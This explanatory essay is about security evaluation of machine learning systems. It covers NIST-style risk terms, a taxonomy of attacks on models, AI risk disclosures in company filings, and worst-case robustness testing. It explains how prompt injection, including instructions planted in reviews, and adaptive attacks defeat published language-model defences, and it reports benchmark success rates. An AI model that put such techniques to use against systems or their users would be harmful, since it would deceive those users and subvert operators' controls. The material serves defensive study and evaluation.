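# Risk-based security evaluation of machine learning systems

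## Attacks on machine learning systems and the parts of a risk

Machine learning systems are computer programs that work from patterns in data instead of rules written by a programmer. Companies and governments use them to filter spam, check identities, rank products and answer questions, and some people have reason to want them to fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on these systems and defences against those attacks. A security evaluation tests how well a system holds up under attack. In a risk-based evaluation, the evaluator also works out which attackers could reach the system, how likely their attacks are to succeed, and what damage a successful attack would do.

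*The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020) is a digest of research and news from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit. At the start of its chapter on risk, Abhishek Gupta, the institute's founder, called on evaluators of machine learning systems to adopt a "risk-aware methodology", especially for security. He wrote that security "gets very little attention at the moment" in discussions of AI ethics, and that when people do talk about risk, they mean the management of organisations and their reputations.

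These claims need different kinds of support. The call for a risk-aware methodology is a recommendation, and a thin one, because Gupta gives no procedure or formula. The closest he comes is advising readers to know what adversaries can do, with Facebook's "red team" (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses) as his example. The remark about AI ethics is a factual claim about a whole field, but he offers no count or survey to support it. His point about organisations is also factual, but vaguer. Organisational risk is the possible financial, legal or operational loss to whoever builds or uses a system, and reputational risk is the part of it that comes from lost trust. Gupta thinks risk includes more than these two, without dismissing either.

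### The parts of a risk

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) assessed six machine learning systems deployed by organisations, one of which helps show what a risk-aware evaluator would have to measure. It belongs to an unnamed online shop. The model scores buyers' reviews, taking into account their content, usefulness and apparent relevance, and the shop displays them from the highest score to the lowest. Shoppers see the top reviews first, so the order influences what they buy. The attacker can post reviews by posing as a genuine buyer, but has no direct access to the training data and can learn how the model scored a review only from its position on the page.

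The terms for breaking such a case into its parts come from ordinary information security. A convenient source is the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012, mainly for federal agencies.

An *asset* is anything the organisation values. The shop's assets include the model, the reviews and the sales that depend on them. NIST also counts intangible assets such as image and reputation. This weakens Gupta's contrast between security and reputation, since an organisation can lose its reputation through a security failure.

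A *threat actor* is the person or group that the evaluator assumes will attack, with stated access, knowledge, resources and aims. The false buyer is one example, and a dishonest employee of the shop would be another. The employee would have quite different access, so the evaluator would get a different result for the same model. A *threat model* is the written statement of which actors, attacks and limits the evaluation assumes.

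A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat actor could exploit. It can be in the model, such as a tendency to give high scores to a certain style of writing regardless of content, or outside the software, such as a shop procedure that lets people review things they never bought.

*Likelihood* has two components in NIST's scheme: the chance that somebody starts the attack within a stated period, and the chance that the attack does harm once it has started. NIST leaves open how to combine them. If both are probabilities, and the question is about a single attack, the arithmetic is

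P(harm) = P(attack starts) × P(harm, given that it starts).

Suppose one attack on the shop has a 1% chance of being tried this year and a 90% chance of doing harm if tried. A second attack has a 50% chance of being tried and a 30% chance of doing harm if tried. The probabilities of harm are 0.9% and 15%, so the second attack is more likely to do harm, even though it looks weaker in a laboratory. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under stated test conditions. It can help estimate only the chance that an attempt does harm, and only if the test resembled the shop.

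*Impact* is the size of the harm. In the shop's case, the harm falls on buyers who trust a false review, sellers who lose business because of it, and the shop itself. *Risk* is the combination of likelihood and impact. NIST allows an assessor to express risk as a single value or as separate values for different kinds of harm.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after defences are in place, and in machine learning it is seldom close to zero. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compare the field with cryptography, where some methods have formal proofs of security under certain conditions. Widely used machine learning algorithms have no such proofs. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

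### Attacks and accidents

Gupta's chapter covers accidents as well as attacks. A self-driving car may make the same mistake whether or not someone intended it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of an article on self-driving cars lists graffiti on traffic signs, bad weather and heavy traffic among the things that make a car's sensors fail. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to make a classifier misread them.

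Estimating likelihood is different for accidents and attacks. For accidents, NIST points assessors to historical evidence and other data, which here could include counts of defaced signs and misreadings. For attacks, it points them to the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, which are much harder to quantify. Adversaries also respond to defences, which NIST calls "threat shifting": they delay, pick a less protected target, use more resources, or change their method. Graffiti doesn't become more confusing in response to a better camera, but a false reviewer whose wording no longer works will probably try other wording or move on to another seller's products.

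The same thing has happened in research on defences. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly published defences that worked well against known attacks, and others then broke them with attacks designed for the purpose. One team got past 13 defences this way. A low success rate for last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence about next year's, because attackers, unlike the weather, adapt to defences.

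The line between failures caused by an adversary and failures that occur without one is not perfectly clear. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause errors without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) counts inherent defects as a source of security threats alongside outside attackers, because an outsider can later exploit a defect from the design stage. Both positions are workable, but an evaluator who takes the narrower one has to remember that a bug that is harmless now may become a vulnerability later.

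### What each attack breaks

Security specialists traditionally sort failures by whether they compromise confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (outputs and data stay correct), or availability (the service keeps running). Vassilev and colleagues organize their taxonomy around the same three properties, but call confidentiality "privacy", as is usual in the field. They also sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and what the attacker must control.

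| Attack | Property it breaks | Stage | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | Use | Control over an input, or the ability to query the model |
| Poisoning | Integrity, sometimes availability | Training | Influence over training data or the training process |
| Model extraction | Confidentiality | Use | The ability to query the model |
| Membership inference | Confidentiality | Use | The ability to query the model |
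| Resource exhaustion | Availability | Use | The ability to query the model |
| Prompt injection | Any of the three | Use | The ability to query the model, or control over text that it will process |

All of these attacks target the data or the model, but an attacker who can steal the shop's administrator password does not need any of those in the table. Chen and Babar collected 52 papers on threats, of which 15 dealt with data, 30 with models and only 7 with the surrounding system. They argue for applying the three properties to the whole system. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity.

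**Evasion** means changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. At the shop, an attacker could word a misleading review so that the model puts it at the top. Evasion is often attempted outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, while Gupta was writing, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face verification that several US states relied on for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else.

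Researchers distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and can only submit inputs and look at the results. The false buyer is in the black-box position. An attacker who knows less is not always less dangerous. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake pages that trick people into giving up passwords) that found 100 evasive samples among 4,600 the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical optimisation common in the academic literature. An evaluator who tested only the sophisticated attacks would have missed these.

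**Poisoning** means corrupting the training data or the training process so that the resulting model misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter, which kept learning from new messages, so that later malicious emails would get through. Poisoning can target a few chosen cases, or it can degrade the model on all inputs until it is useless. Because of the second kind, the taxonomy also lists poisoning under availability.

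Gupta describes evasion differently from the taxonomy. He writes that adversaries mount evasion attacks through "mechanisms like data poisoning, model inversion, model dumping". In Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, poisoning happens during training and evasion happens when the model is in use, while model inversion (reconstructing typical training examples from a model) is a breach of privacy. Gupta's chapter also summarizes a paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues that treats evasion as a change to the inputs of a finished model, which is closer to the taxonomy.

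His version has some merit, because poisoning can prepare for evasion. The Gmail attackers poisoned a filter to evade it later. In a backdoor attack, the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later presents inputs that contain it. Separating poisoning from evasion still helps in estimating a risk, because poisoning requires access to the training data. The false buyer has that access only if the shop retrains its model on posted reviews.

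**Model extraction** means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. The false buyer might watch how the shop's model ranks different reviews and use the results to build an imitation. Attackers generally can't make an exact copy, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but an imitation can still be useful, and extraction is often a step towards another attack. With a good enough imitation, the attacker could test misleading reviews in private and post only the ones likely to rank well. The impact of extraction is therefore hard to judge on its own.

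**Membership inference** means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a medical study of patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a named person's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis.

**Resource exhaustion** attacks use inputs that require unusual amounts of computation. Vassilev and colleagues call these "energy-latency attacks", and the inputs are also known as sponge examples. At the shop, the attacker would post reviews that take the model so long to process that new reviews appear late. The impact of the same technique can be much greater on other systems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of work on sponge examples by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gives the hypothetical case of a self-driving car that responds too slowly to brake in time.

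**Prompt injection** means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that the model acts against its operator's or user's wishes. It works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker can type the instructions in directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave them in a web page or document that the model will process later. Vassilev and colleagues list both forms under availability, integrity and privacy. (NIST has posted an error notice for the page where their index begins, but their discussion of indirect injection covers the same three headings.) For generative systems, they add a fourth heading, misuse, which covers attacks that bypass a developer's restrictions on harmful outputs.

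If the shop also used a language model to summarise each product's reviews, an attacker could put instructions to the model in a review. An instruction to praise the product whatever other buyers had written would break integrity, and an instruction to produce no summary would break availability. The attack could also break confidentiality if the model had access to customers' orders, but a model with access only to public reviews would have little to leak.

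## The view that AI risk is a risk to the organisation

Preventing any of these attacks would cost the online shop money, and its managers also have to pay for warehouses, staff and lawyers. Companies compare such demands through enterprise risk management, in which an attack on a machine learning model is one more event that could keep the company from its goals, like a warehouse fire or a lawsuit. There is a good case for this organisational sense of risk, although Gupta found it too narrow.

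### How companies manage risk

The usual references are ISO 31000 and the COSO framework. The first, a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The second, published by a committee of US accounting and auditing associations, similarly ties risk to a company's strategy and business objectives. Both definitions cover anything that might affect the objectives a company sets for itself, and neither mentions attackers or models.

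*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) uses a different ISO definition, which, like NIST's, combines consequence with likelihood. This definition does not specify who suffers the consequence. In ISO 31000, a consequence matters because of its effect on the organisation's objectives, so harm to a customer counts only if the customer's welfare is one of those objectives or the harm affects another, such as sales.

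The board then sets a risk appetite, COSO's term for the kinds and amount of risk a company will accept in pursuit of value. Each risk gets an owner, a named person who has the authority to act on it and is accountable for it. The owner can avoid the risk by withdrawing the system, reduce it with a defence, share it through insurance or a contract, or accept it.

COSO applied its framework to AI in 2021, in guidance that the consulting firm Deloitte helped to write. The guidance openly serves a company's own interest. According to Strategic Finance's *COSO issues guidance on AI*, its purpose was to align risk management with strategy and make AI projects more likely to succeed.

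The best argument for the approach is that no company can fix everything. A security engineer may report that an attack on the review model succeeds 90% of the time, but a board can't tell from this whether to spend money on the model or on fire doors. It can compare the two once somebody has estimated how much an attack and a fire would each cost the company. Another advantage is that the method covers accidents, since a company can lose a great deal without an attacker. Tan and colleagues mention a property company that lost more than $420 million after its automated system bought over 6,000 houses using inaccurate price forecasts.

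Security failures can also be expensive enough to interest a board. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that a company's shares underperform by about 8.9% in the year after an extreme cyber incident and 14% over two years. Only the two-year figure is statistically significant, and the estimate covers cyber incidents in general. Still, a security team is more likely to get a budget if it can point to losses on this scale rather than only to a weakness.

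Self-interest can protect outsiders too if the law penalises companies for harming them, because a board that cares only about the company would have to take the penalties seriously. The same study describes a photo app that, according to US regulators, had misled users about facial recognition and its handling of their pictures. In 2021 the regulators made the company delete the models it had built from those pictures. Under the European Union's AI Act, fines for some infringements can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

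### An entry in the shop's risk register

A risk register is an organisation's list of its risks, usually with one row for each. Managers use it to see who is responsible for a risk and whether anything has changed since they last looked. The hypothetical entry below is for the review-scoring system, and its sums of money are invented. Its 15% likelihood is the chance of harm from the second attack in the earlier arithmetic.

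| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A false buyer posts misleading reviews that the model places at the top of the page |
| Objective at stake | Shoppers trust the reviews and keep buying |
| Weaknesses | The model favours a certain style of writing; people can review products they never bought |
| Likelihood | 15% a year |
| Impact on the shop | $400,000 in refunds, lost sales and staff time |
| Expected loss | $60,000 a year |
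| Owner | Head of the online marketplace |
| Present control | Staff remove reviews that shoppers report |
| Response | Reduce: accept reviews only from confirmed buyers, at $25,000 a year |
| Residual risk | 5% a year, or an expected loss of $20,000 |
| Next review | In three months, or sooner if complaints rise |

The expected loss is the likelihood multiplied by the impact. The new control would lower it by $40,000 a year and cost $25,000, so the board has a reason to pay. Many companies use grades such as "high" and "medium" instead of sums of money, which makes the entry quicker to write but gives the board less help deciding how much to spend.

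The result depends on the 15% likelihood estimate. If the control always removes two-thirds of the likelihood, it costs more than it saves when the true likelihood is below about 9%. A manager who guessed 15% could easily have guessed 8%, and the register would look equally precise with either figure.

### What large companies tell investors

Risk registers are normally private, but some of their contents become public in annual reports. US public companies describe what might hurt them in the "Risk Factors" section of their yearly filing for investors, Form 10-K. The Conference Board, a business membership group and think tank, and the data firm ESGAUGE counted mentions of AI in the filings of the large US companies that make up the S&P 500 index.

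According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, 12% of the companies disclosed a material risk from AI in 2023, meaning one that could matter to investors. By 2025 the share was 72%, based on filings available by 15 August. The number of financial companies disclosing such a risk rose from 14 to 63, and the number of health care companies from 5 to 47. Journal of Accountancy's *Reputation, security, compliance* (2025) gives a 2024 figure of 58% and describes the 72% as a share of the companies that had reported so far.

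The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives a later count, using data to December 2025, that puts the share at 83%. Both figures are for 2025, so the difference between them is not a year's growth. The definition of AI is also broad, covering robotics and automation as well as machine learning (Vien, 2025, *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*).

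In the August count, 38% of companies named a reputational risk, more than named any other kind. Forty-five companies were worried about projects that disappoint or that people see as ineffective, 42 about mistakes by AI that deals directly with consumers, and 24 about privacy and data protection. A project can disappoint without an attacker, but a privacy breach, which these 24 companies presented as a danger to their reputation, may well be a security failure. The reputational and security categories therefore overlap.

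Cybersecurity came second, at 20%, the same as in 2024, while disclosure of AI risk in general rose from 58% to 72%. Within this category, 40 companies wrote about AI making cyberattacks larger or more sophisticated, 18 about weaknesses at suppliers, and 17 about data breaches and unauthorised access.

The largest of these groups is worried mainly about attackers who *use* AI, which a company could worry about without running any models of its own. The 20% is therefore a poor guide to how many companies have thought about evasion or poisoning, and the true number may be much lower. *The Most Common AI “Risk Factor” Categories*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, does include adversarial attacks on models among the issues that filings raise.

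Forty-one companies cited changing regulation, 12 cited compliance and enforcement, and 6 cited open legal questions such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Intellectual property appeared in 24 companies' filings, privacy as a separate risk in 13, and the cost and difficulty of adopting the technology in 8.

The Conference Board's study of the S&P Europe 350, an index of large European companies, uses data up to January 2026 and finds a similar rise since 2023. European companies, however, most often present AI as something that multiplies cyber threats, and some mention adversarial machine learning and the manipulation of AI systems.

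The European study calls reputation a "transmission channel". A model gives biased or misleading answers, customers and regulators lose trust, and the company loses sales or ends up in court. In US filings, reputation is more of a broad category for many kinds of visible failure. Part of the difference between the two regions may therefore come from how companies label failures. If the shop's model promoted a false review, one company might call that a security problem and another a reputational one.

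### From disclosure to practice

A disclosure is evidence that a company thinks investors should know about a risk, or at least that leaving it out would be unwise. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive", but still finds the choice of risks revealing. Companies also watch each other, and in Goodwin's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* (2025), the lawyer Kaitlin Betancourt warns that a company may be "the outlier" if its filing doesn't mention AI. Such pressure could explain some of the rise from 12% to 83% without any change in the danger.

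The counts also vary by source. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites a Maastricht University study in which 43% of filers mentioned AI risk in 2024, while The Conference Board's figure for the same year was 58%. It also cites the Autonomy Institute, which found that 380 of 503 filings in 2025 had added or expanded a description of AI risk. This last figure measures changes in the text, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. All of these counts show that disclosure has risen steeply.

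An investor can't learn from any of them whether a company has tested its models. The shop could truthfully warn that manipulated reviews might damage its brand without ever trying to manipulate them itself. Information about what companies do has to come from other sources, and there is less of it. ISS-Corporate, which collects data on corporate governance, found that 24% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI policies or frameworks in 2025 and 22% disclosed that their board oversaw AI. Both shares are far below 83%, though a company may have a policy that it doesn't publish.

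The Conference Board's survey of 130 executives, most of them at US public companies, supports that explanation. Morrison (2026) reports in *AI Governance* that 63% of the companies had a company-wide AI framework or set of principles, 52% had a central council or committee, and 12% had no formal coordination. Among those putting principles into practice, the most common steps were internal governance and staff training (53% each), while 44% had applied the principles to system design. The executives were describing their own companies, and having a committee does not mean that a company tests its systems against attacks.

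The executives' ranking of the risks also differed from the one in the filings. When The Conference Board asked which AI risks were most significant to their company, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches, compared with 33% for privacy. The two rankings are hard to compare, since 130 individuals answered the survey question, while lawyers at several hundred companies drafted the filings. But the survey is a reason not to conclude from the filings that companies care about reputation instead of security.

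The filings are also weak evidence for Gupta's remark. He was writing about AI ethics in 2020, and a document for investors naturally focuses on what could happen to the company.

### Comparison with a security risk assessment

A security risk assessment starts from the threats to a system and considers the damage they could do, whereas enterprise risk management starts from the company's objectives and identifies what could interfere with them.

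| | Enterprise risk management | Security risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | Anything that could affect the organisation's objectives, from attacks to failed projects | A system, its data, its weaknesses and the threats to it |
| Whose loss counts | The organisation's own, including the cost of harming others | The organisation's; in NIST's guide, outsiders' as well |
| Whether the assessor models an adversary | Seldom in detail; an attack is one possible cause of loss | Yes, for deliberate threats: access, capability, intent and choice of target |
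| Evidence | Past losses, audits, legal advice, managers' estimates | Attack tests, known vulnerabilities, records of incidents, intelligence about attackers |
| When the risk becomes visible | Often when a loss, complaint or lawsuit reaches managers | In a test before the attack, if the test is a good one; otherwise through monitoring |
| Usual response | Avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk, within the board's appetite | Remove the weakness or add a defence, then assess what remains |

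The Conference Board notes that reputational and cybersecurity risks can emerge quickly, while legal risk may involve long litigation. A company could therefore resolve a security incident in a week and still be paying legal costs from it years later.

The two methods work best together. The shop needs a likelihood for its register, and a security assessment is the obvious way to get one. Testers could measure what share of misleading reviews reach the top of the page, and somebody would then have to estimate how often a false buyer will try to post one. The register puts the result in front of people who control money. If the shop keeps a register but skips the assessment, it will assign an owner and a budget to the risk based on a made-up likelihood.

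### Harm that costs the organisation nothing

The main objection to the organisational view is that the organisation may never suffer for the harm its system causes. Tan and colleagues limit organisational risk to financial and reputational damage, and they write that an organisation may suffer this damage when its system "is shown" to have bad consequences for safety, fairness, security, privacy or the environment. If nobody shows these consequences, the organisation may lose nothing even though the people affected are still harmed.

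Tan and colleagues observe that an organisation's reputation can also suffer when the public merely perceives that a system might cause harm, and give the example of a police department that was trying out a robot. Organisational risk can therefore be out of proportion to the harm, in either direction.

The shop's entry hides this problem, because its $400,000 assumes that false reviews always come to light. Suppose that this happens only one time in five, and that otherwise the shop loses nothing. Its expected loss falls to

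0.15 × 0.2 × $400,000 = $12,000 a year.

The new control would now save the shop $8,000 a year and still cost $25,000, so a board that looked only at the register would turn it down. The shoppers have bought the same bad products either way. Worse, a monitoring system that exposed every attack might raise the shop's expected loss back to $60,000, which gives the owner of the risk a motive not to look. (Early detection could also make each incident cheaper, so the motive won't always be there.)

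Some attacks on machine learning illustrate this objection particularly well. In the rare-disease study described earlier, the attacker only has to query the model, and the queries may look like any other user's. The attacker learns a patient's secret, and the hospital may never find out.

Older work on software risk has the same bias towards the organisation. In Susan Sherer's list of twelve software risks, Tan and colleagues found one, safety, that covered effects on users, society or the environment. In Higuera and Haimes's list of 64, they found two that addressed risks to users. Most of the others were threats to the project's success.

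ISO 31000 lets a company make its customers' welfare an objective, as defenders of enterprise risk management can point out, but the company has to choose to do so. Fines and lawsuits also make some outsiders' losses expensive for the company, but they work much less well for undetected harm, since a regulator can't fine a company for an attack that nobody has noticed.

A better reply is that security assessment also begins with the organisation, yet its standards include harm to outsiders. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) tells assessors to consider an organisation's missions and business functions, but it sorts harm into five groups: harm to operations, assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation. Harm to individuals includes injury, loss of life, identity theft and the loss of personal information, and harm to the nation includes damage to critical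 infrastructure.

An assessor who followed the guide at the shop would class deceived buyers as individuals and honest sellers as other organisations, and would record their losses whether or not the shop ever had to pay for them. So an organisation can keep its risk registers and risk owners and still consider losses other than its own.

How much this achieves is less certain. The federal agencies that NIST had in mind exist to serve the public, but a private company can leave out the last three groups. The guide also doesn't specify how much weight to give a dollar lost by a buyer relative to a dollar lost by the shop. Companies may already be using frameworks with a similarly wide scope. In The Conference Board's survey, the external framework companies most often followed, at 70%, was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a separate document that also covers harm to people. The survey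 doesn't show whether those companies have ever paid for a defence because of harm to somebody else.

Counting such harm could change the shop's decision. Suppose a successful attack costs buyers $300,000 in total, whether or not anyone discovers it. The new control lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 15% to 5%, which saves buyers an expected $30,000 a year. Adding the $8,000 that the shop itself saves brings the benefit to $38,000, so the control is again worth its $25,000 cost, provided the board is willing to spend the shop's money on preventing buyers' losses.

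## The view that security should be measured by the worst case

The 15% in the shop's risk register is a guess about what false buyers will do. Many researchers in adversarial machine learning would keep such guesses out of a security evaluation. They would measure worst-case robustness by stating what an attacker can do, searching for the most damaging use of that ability, and reporting how well the model performs against it.

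The main reason to measure security by the worst case is that attackers choose their inputs. Suppose the shop's model gives low scores to 999 of every 1,000 misleading reviews. The average is good, but a false buyer who discovers the wording of the remaining review can reuse it on other products. *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning in Network Security* (Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues, 2019) states that adversaries in network security constantly probe machine learning systems with inputs designed to get past them. A system's average performance on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how it will handle inputs designed to evade it.

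These researchers also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a test should measure the strength of the defence rather than the limitations of the attacker, so they allow the attacker plenty of computing power. They accept that some real protections work because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't count a defence as secure in this way if a cluster of ordinary processors could beat it in 24 hours.

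### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

The usual measure comes from image classification. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within a stated bound. For n test images,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of images xᵢ for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε).

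Here yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ, f gives the model's answer, δ is the attacker's change to the image, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and ε is the largest size allowed. One common measure of size is the biggest change to any single pixel. The attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes this kind of test as the "standard" threat model for neural networks.

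Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly, which is a clean accuracy of 94%. The evaluators then try two attacks. The first makes the model misclassify 300 of the 940 images and the second 250, including 130 that are misclassified under both. At least one attack therefore succeeds on 300 + 250 − 130 = 420 images, and 520 stay correct under both. Robust accuracy would be 64% if the evaluators tested only the first attack and 69% if they tested only the second, but an attacker can use whichever one works on each image, so they have to report 52%.

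Even 52% is only an upper limit. An image that an attack has broken is certainly not robust, but the images that survived may still be vulnerable, because nobody can try every possible change. If a third attack broke another 200 images, the figure would drop to 32% even though the model had not changed.

A lower limit requires proof, which formal verification can sometimes provide by showing that no change within the bound would alter the model's answer for a particular image. If it succeeded for 300 of the images, the true robust accuracy would lie between 30% and 52%. According to *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020), these methods don't scale to large industrial tasks without losing rigour.

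The formula considers the worst change to each image but then averages over the images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that it is therefore not a worst-case guarantee. An attacker who can choose the image will choose one of the 480 on which the model is already known to fail.

Robust accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Schwerdtner and colleagues describe an alternative from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, "adversarial risk", which replaces the count of correct answers with a loss L:

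adversarial risk = average over inputs x of the largest L(f(x + δ), y) that any allowed δ can cause.

With a suitable L, failing to detect a pedestrian on the road can count for more than failing to detect one on the pavement.

### Defences that failed against better attacks

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, so a weak attack makes a defence look strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and got past seven. The standard attacks of the time followed the model's gradient, which shows how its output responds to small changes in each part of the input. Some defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the errors it would have led to in the model.

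By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defences that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported. They also describe a warning sign, "hardness inversion", in which a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so this result means the evaluators didn't make full use of the stronger attacker's abilities.

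Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defences for language models. They tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce what its developer forbids. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated ones, and most reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The 12 results can't be used to rank the defences, because the team followed each defence's own test procedure.

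One of the defences relied on a check meant to be secret from the attacker. Secrecy helped, but not nearly enough, since the attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the check and 95% with it.

The team also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded on every case. With images, by contrast, simple programs had found errors far better than people did. Someone testing a language model therefore can't trust a low success rate from a standard program. This makes worst-case evaluation expensive, since large-scale human testing costs a lot, as Nasr and colleagues admit.

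### Benchmarks and system cards in 2025 and 2026

Nasr and colleagues found no single evaluation procedure for language model defences, and existing benchmarks can quickly stop being useful. The AI developer Anthropic replaced one of its prompt injection benchmarks because its Claude models had almost saturated it, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Anthropic built the replacement with the security firm Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The new benchmark has 1,130 attacks, all indirect prompt injections, and 28 scenarios that cover coding, using software tools and operating graphical interfaces.

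Developers publish such results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, in which a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for the earlier Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors', so independent replication would be valuable.

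Older results show that attacks succeed more often when attackers get more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a different Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat, a technology news site, cites the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, in which attacks through a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

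If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The last column of the table applies this formula to the one-attempt rates.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
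| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The real rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. The attacker soon succeeds in the easy ones, so further attempts go into those where attacks rarely work. An evaluator should therefore measure the risk from many attempts by testing about as many as a real attacker could make, rather than calculating it from the rate for one. A false buyer with three accounts might post 15 misleading reviews, while someone sending automated emails to an AI assistant could make thousands of attempts.

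Attack success also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 did badly with a graphical interface but resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat later reported that an attacker that adapted to the model succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The later test may have been harder, so these results don't show that the newer model was weaker.

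The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This result has the same limitation as the 52% in the image example. Even if attackers never improved and each scenario counted as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The 2.0% on the newer benchmark is open to further doubt because its 1,130 attacks are a fixed list, and Nasr and colleagues showed that a good score against a fixed list can mean little.

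### Whether real attackers face these limits

Much of the criticism of worst-case testing concerns the bound ε. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Many of these papers justified the rules on security grounds. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes too small for a person to notice, but found no compelling example.

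In one of their examples, people who illegally stream a boxing match have to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but their viewers will put up with a badly cropped picture. In another, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. In a third, a spammer writes each message from scratch. The shop's false buyer also writes reviews from scratch, with no original to stay close to. If the shop's testers changed only a few words of existing reviews, they would be working under a limit the attacker doesn't have.

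The bound is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but counts as a large change by the usual measures. Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known defence for recognising handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated bound. When they ignored the bound and altered only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, the model's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

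An attacker can sometimes succeed by submitting unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Against the model with 94% clean accuracy, this would take about 17 attempts on average. Many defences lower clean accuracy, and if one lowered it to 87%, the attacker would need about eight.

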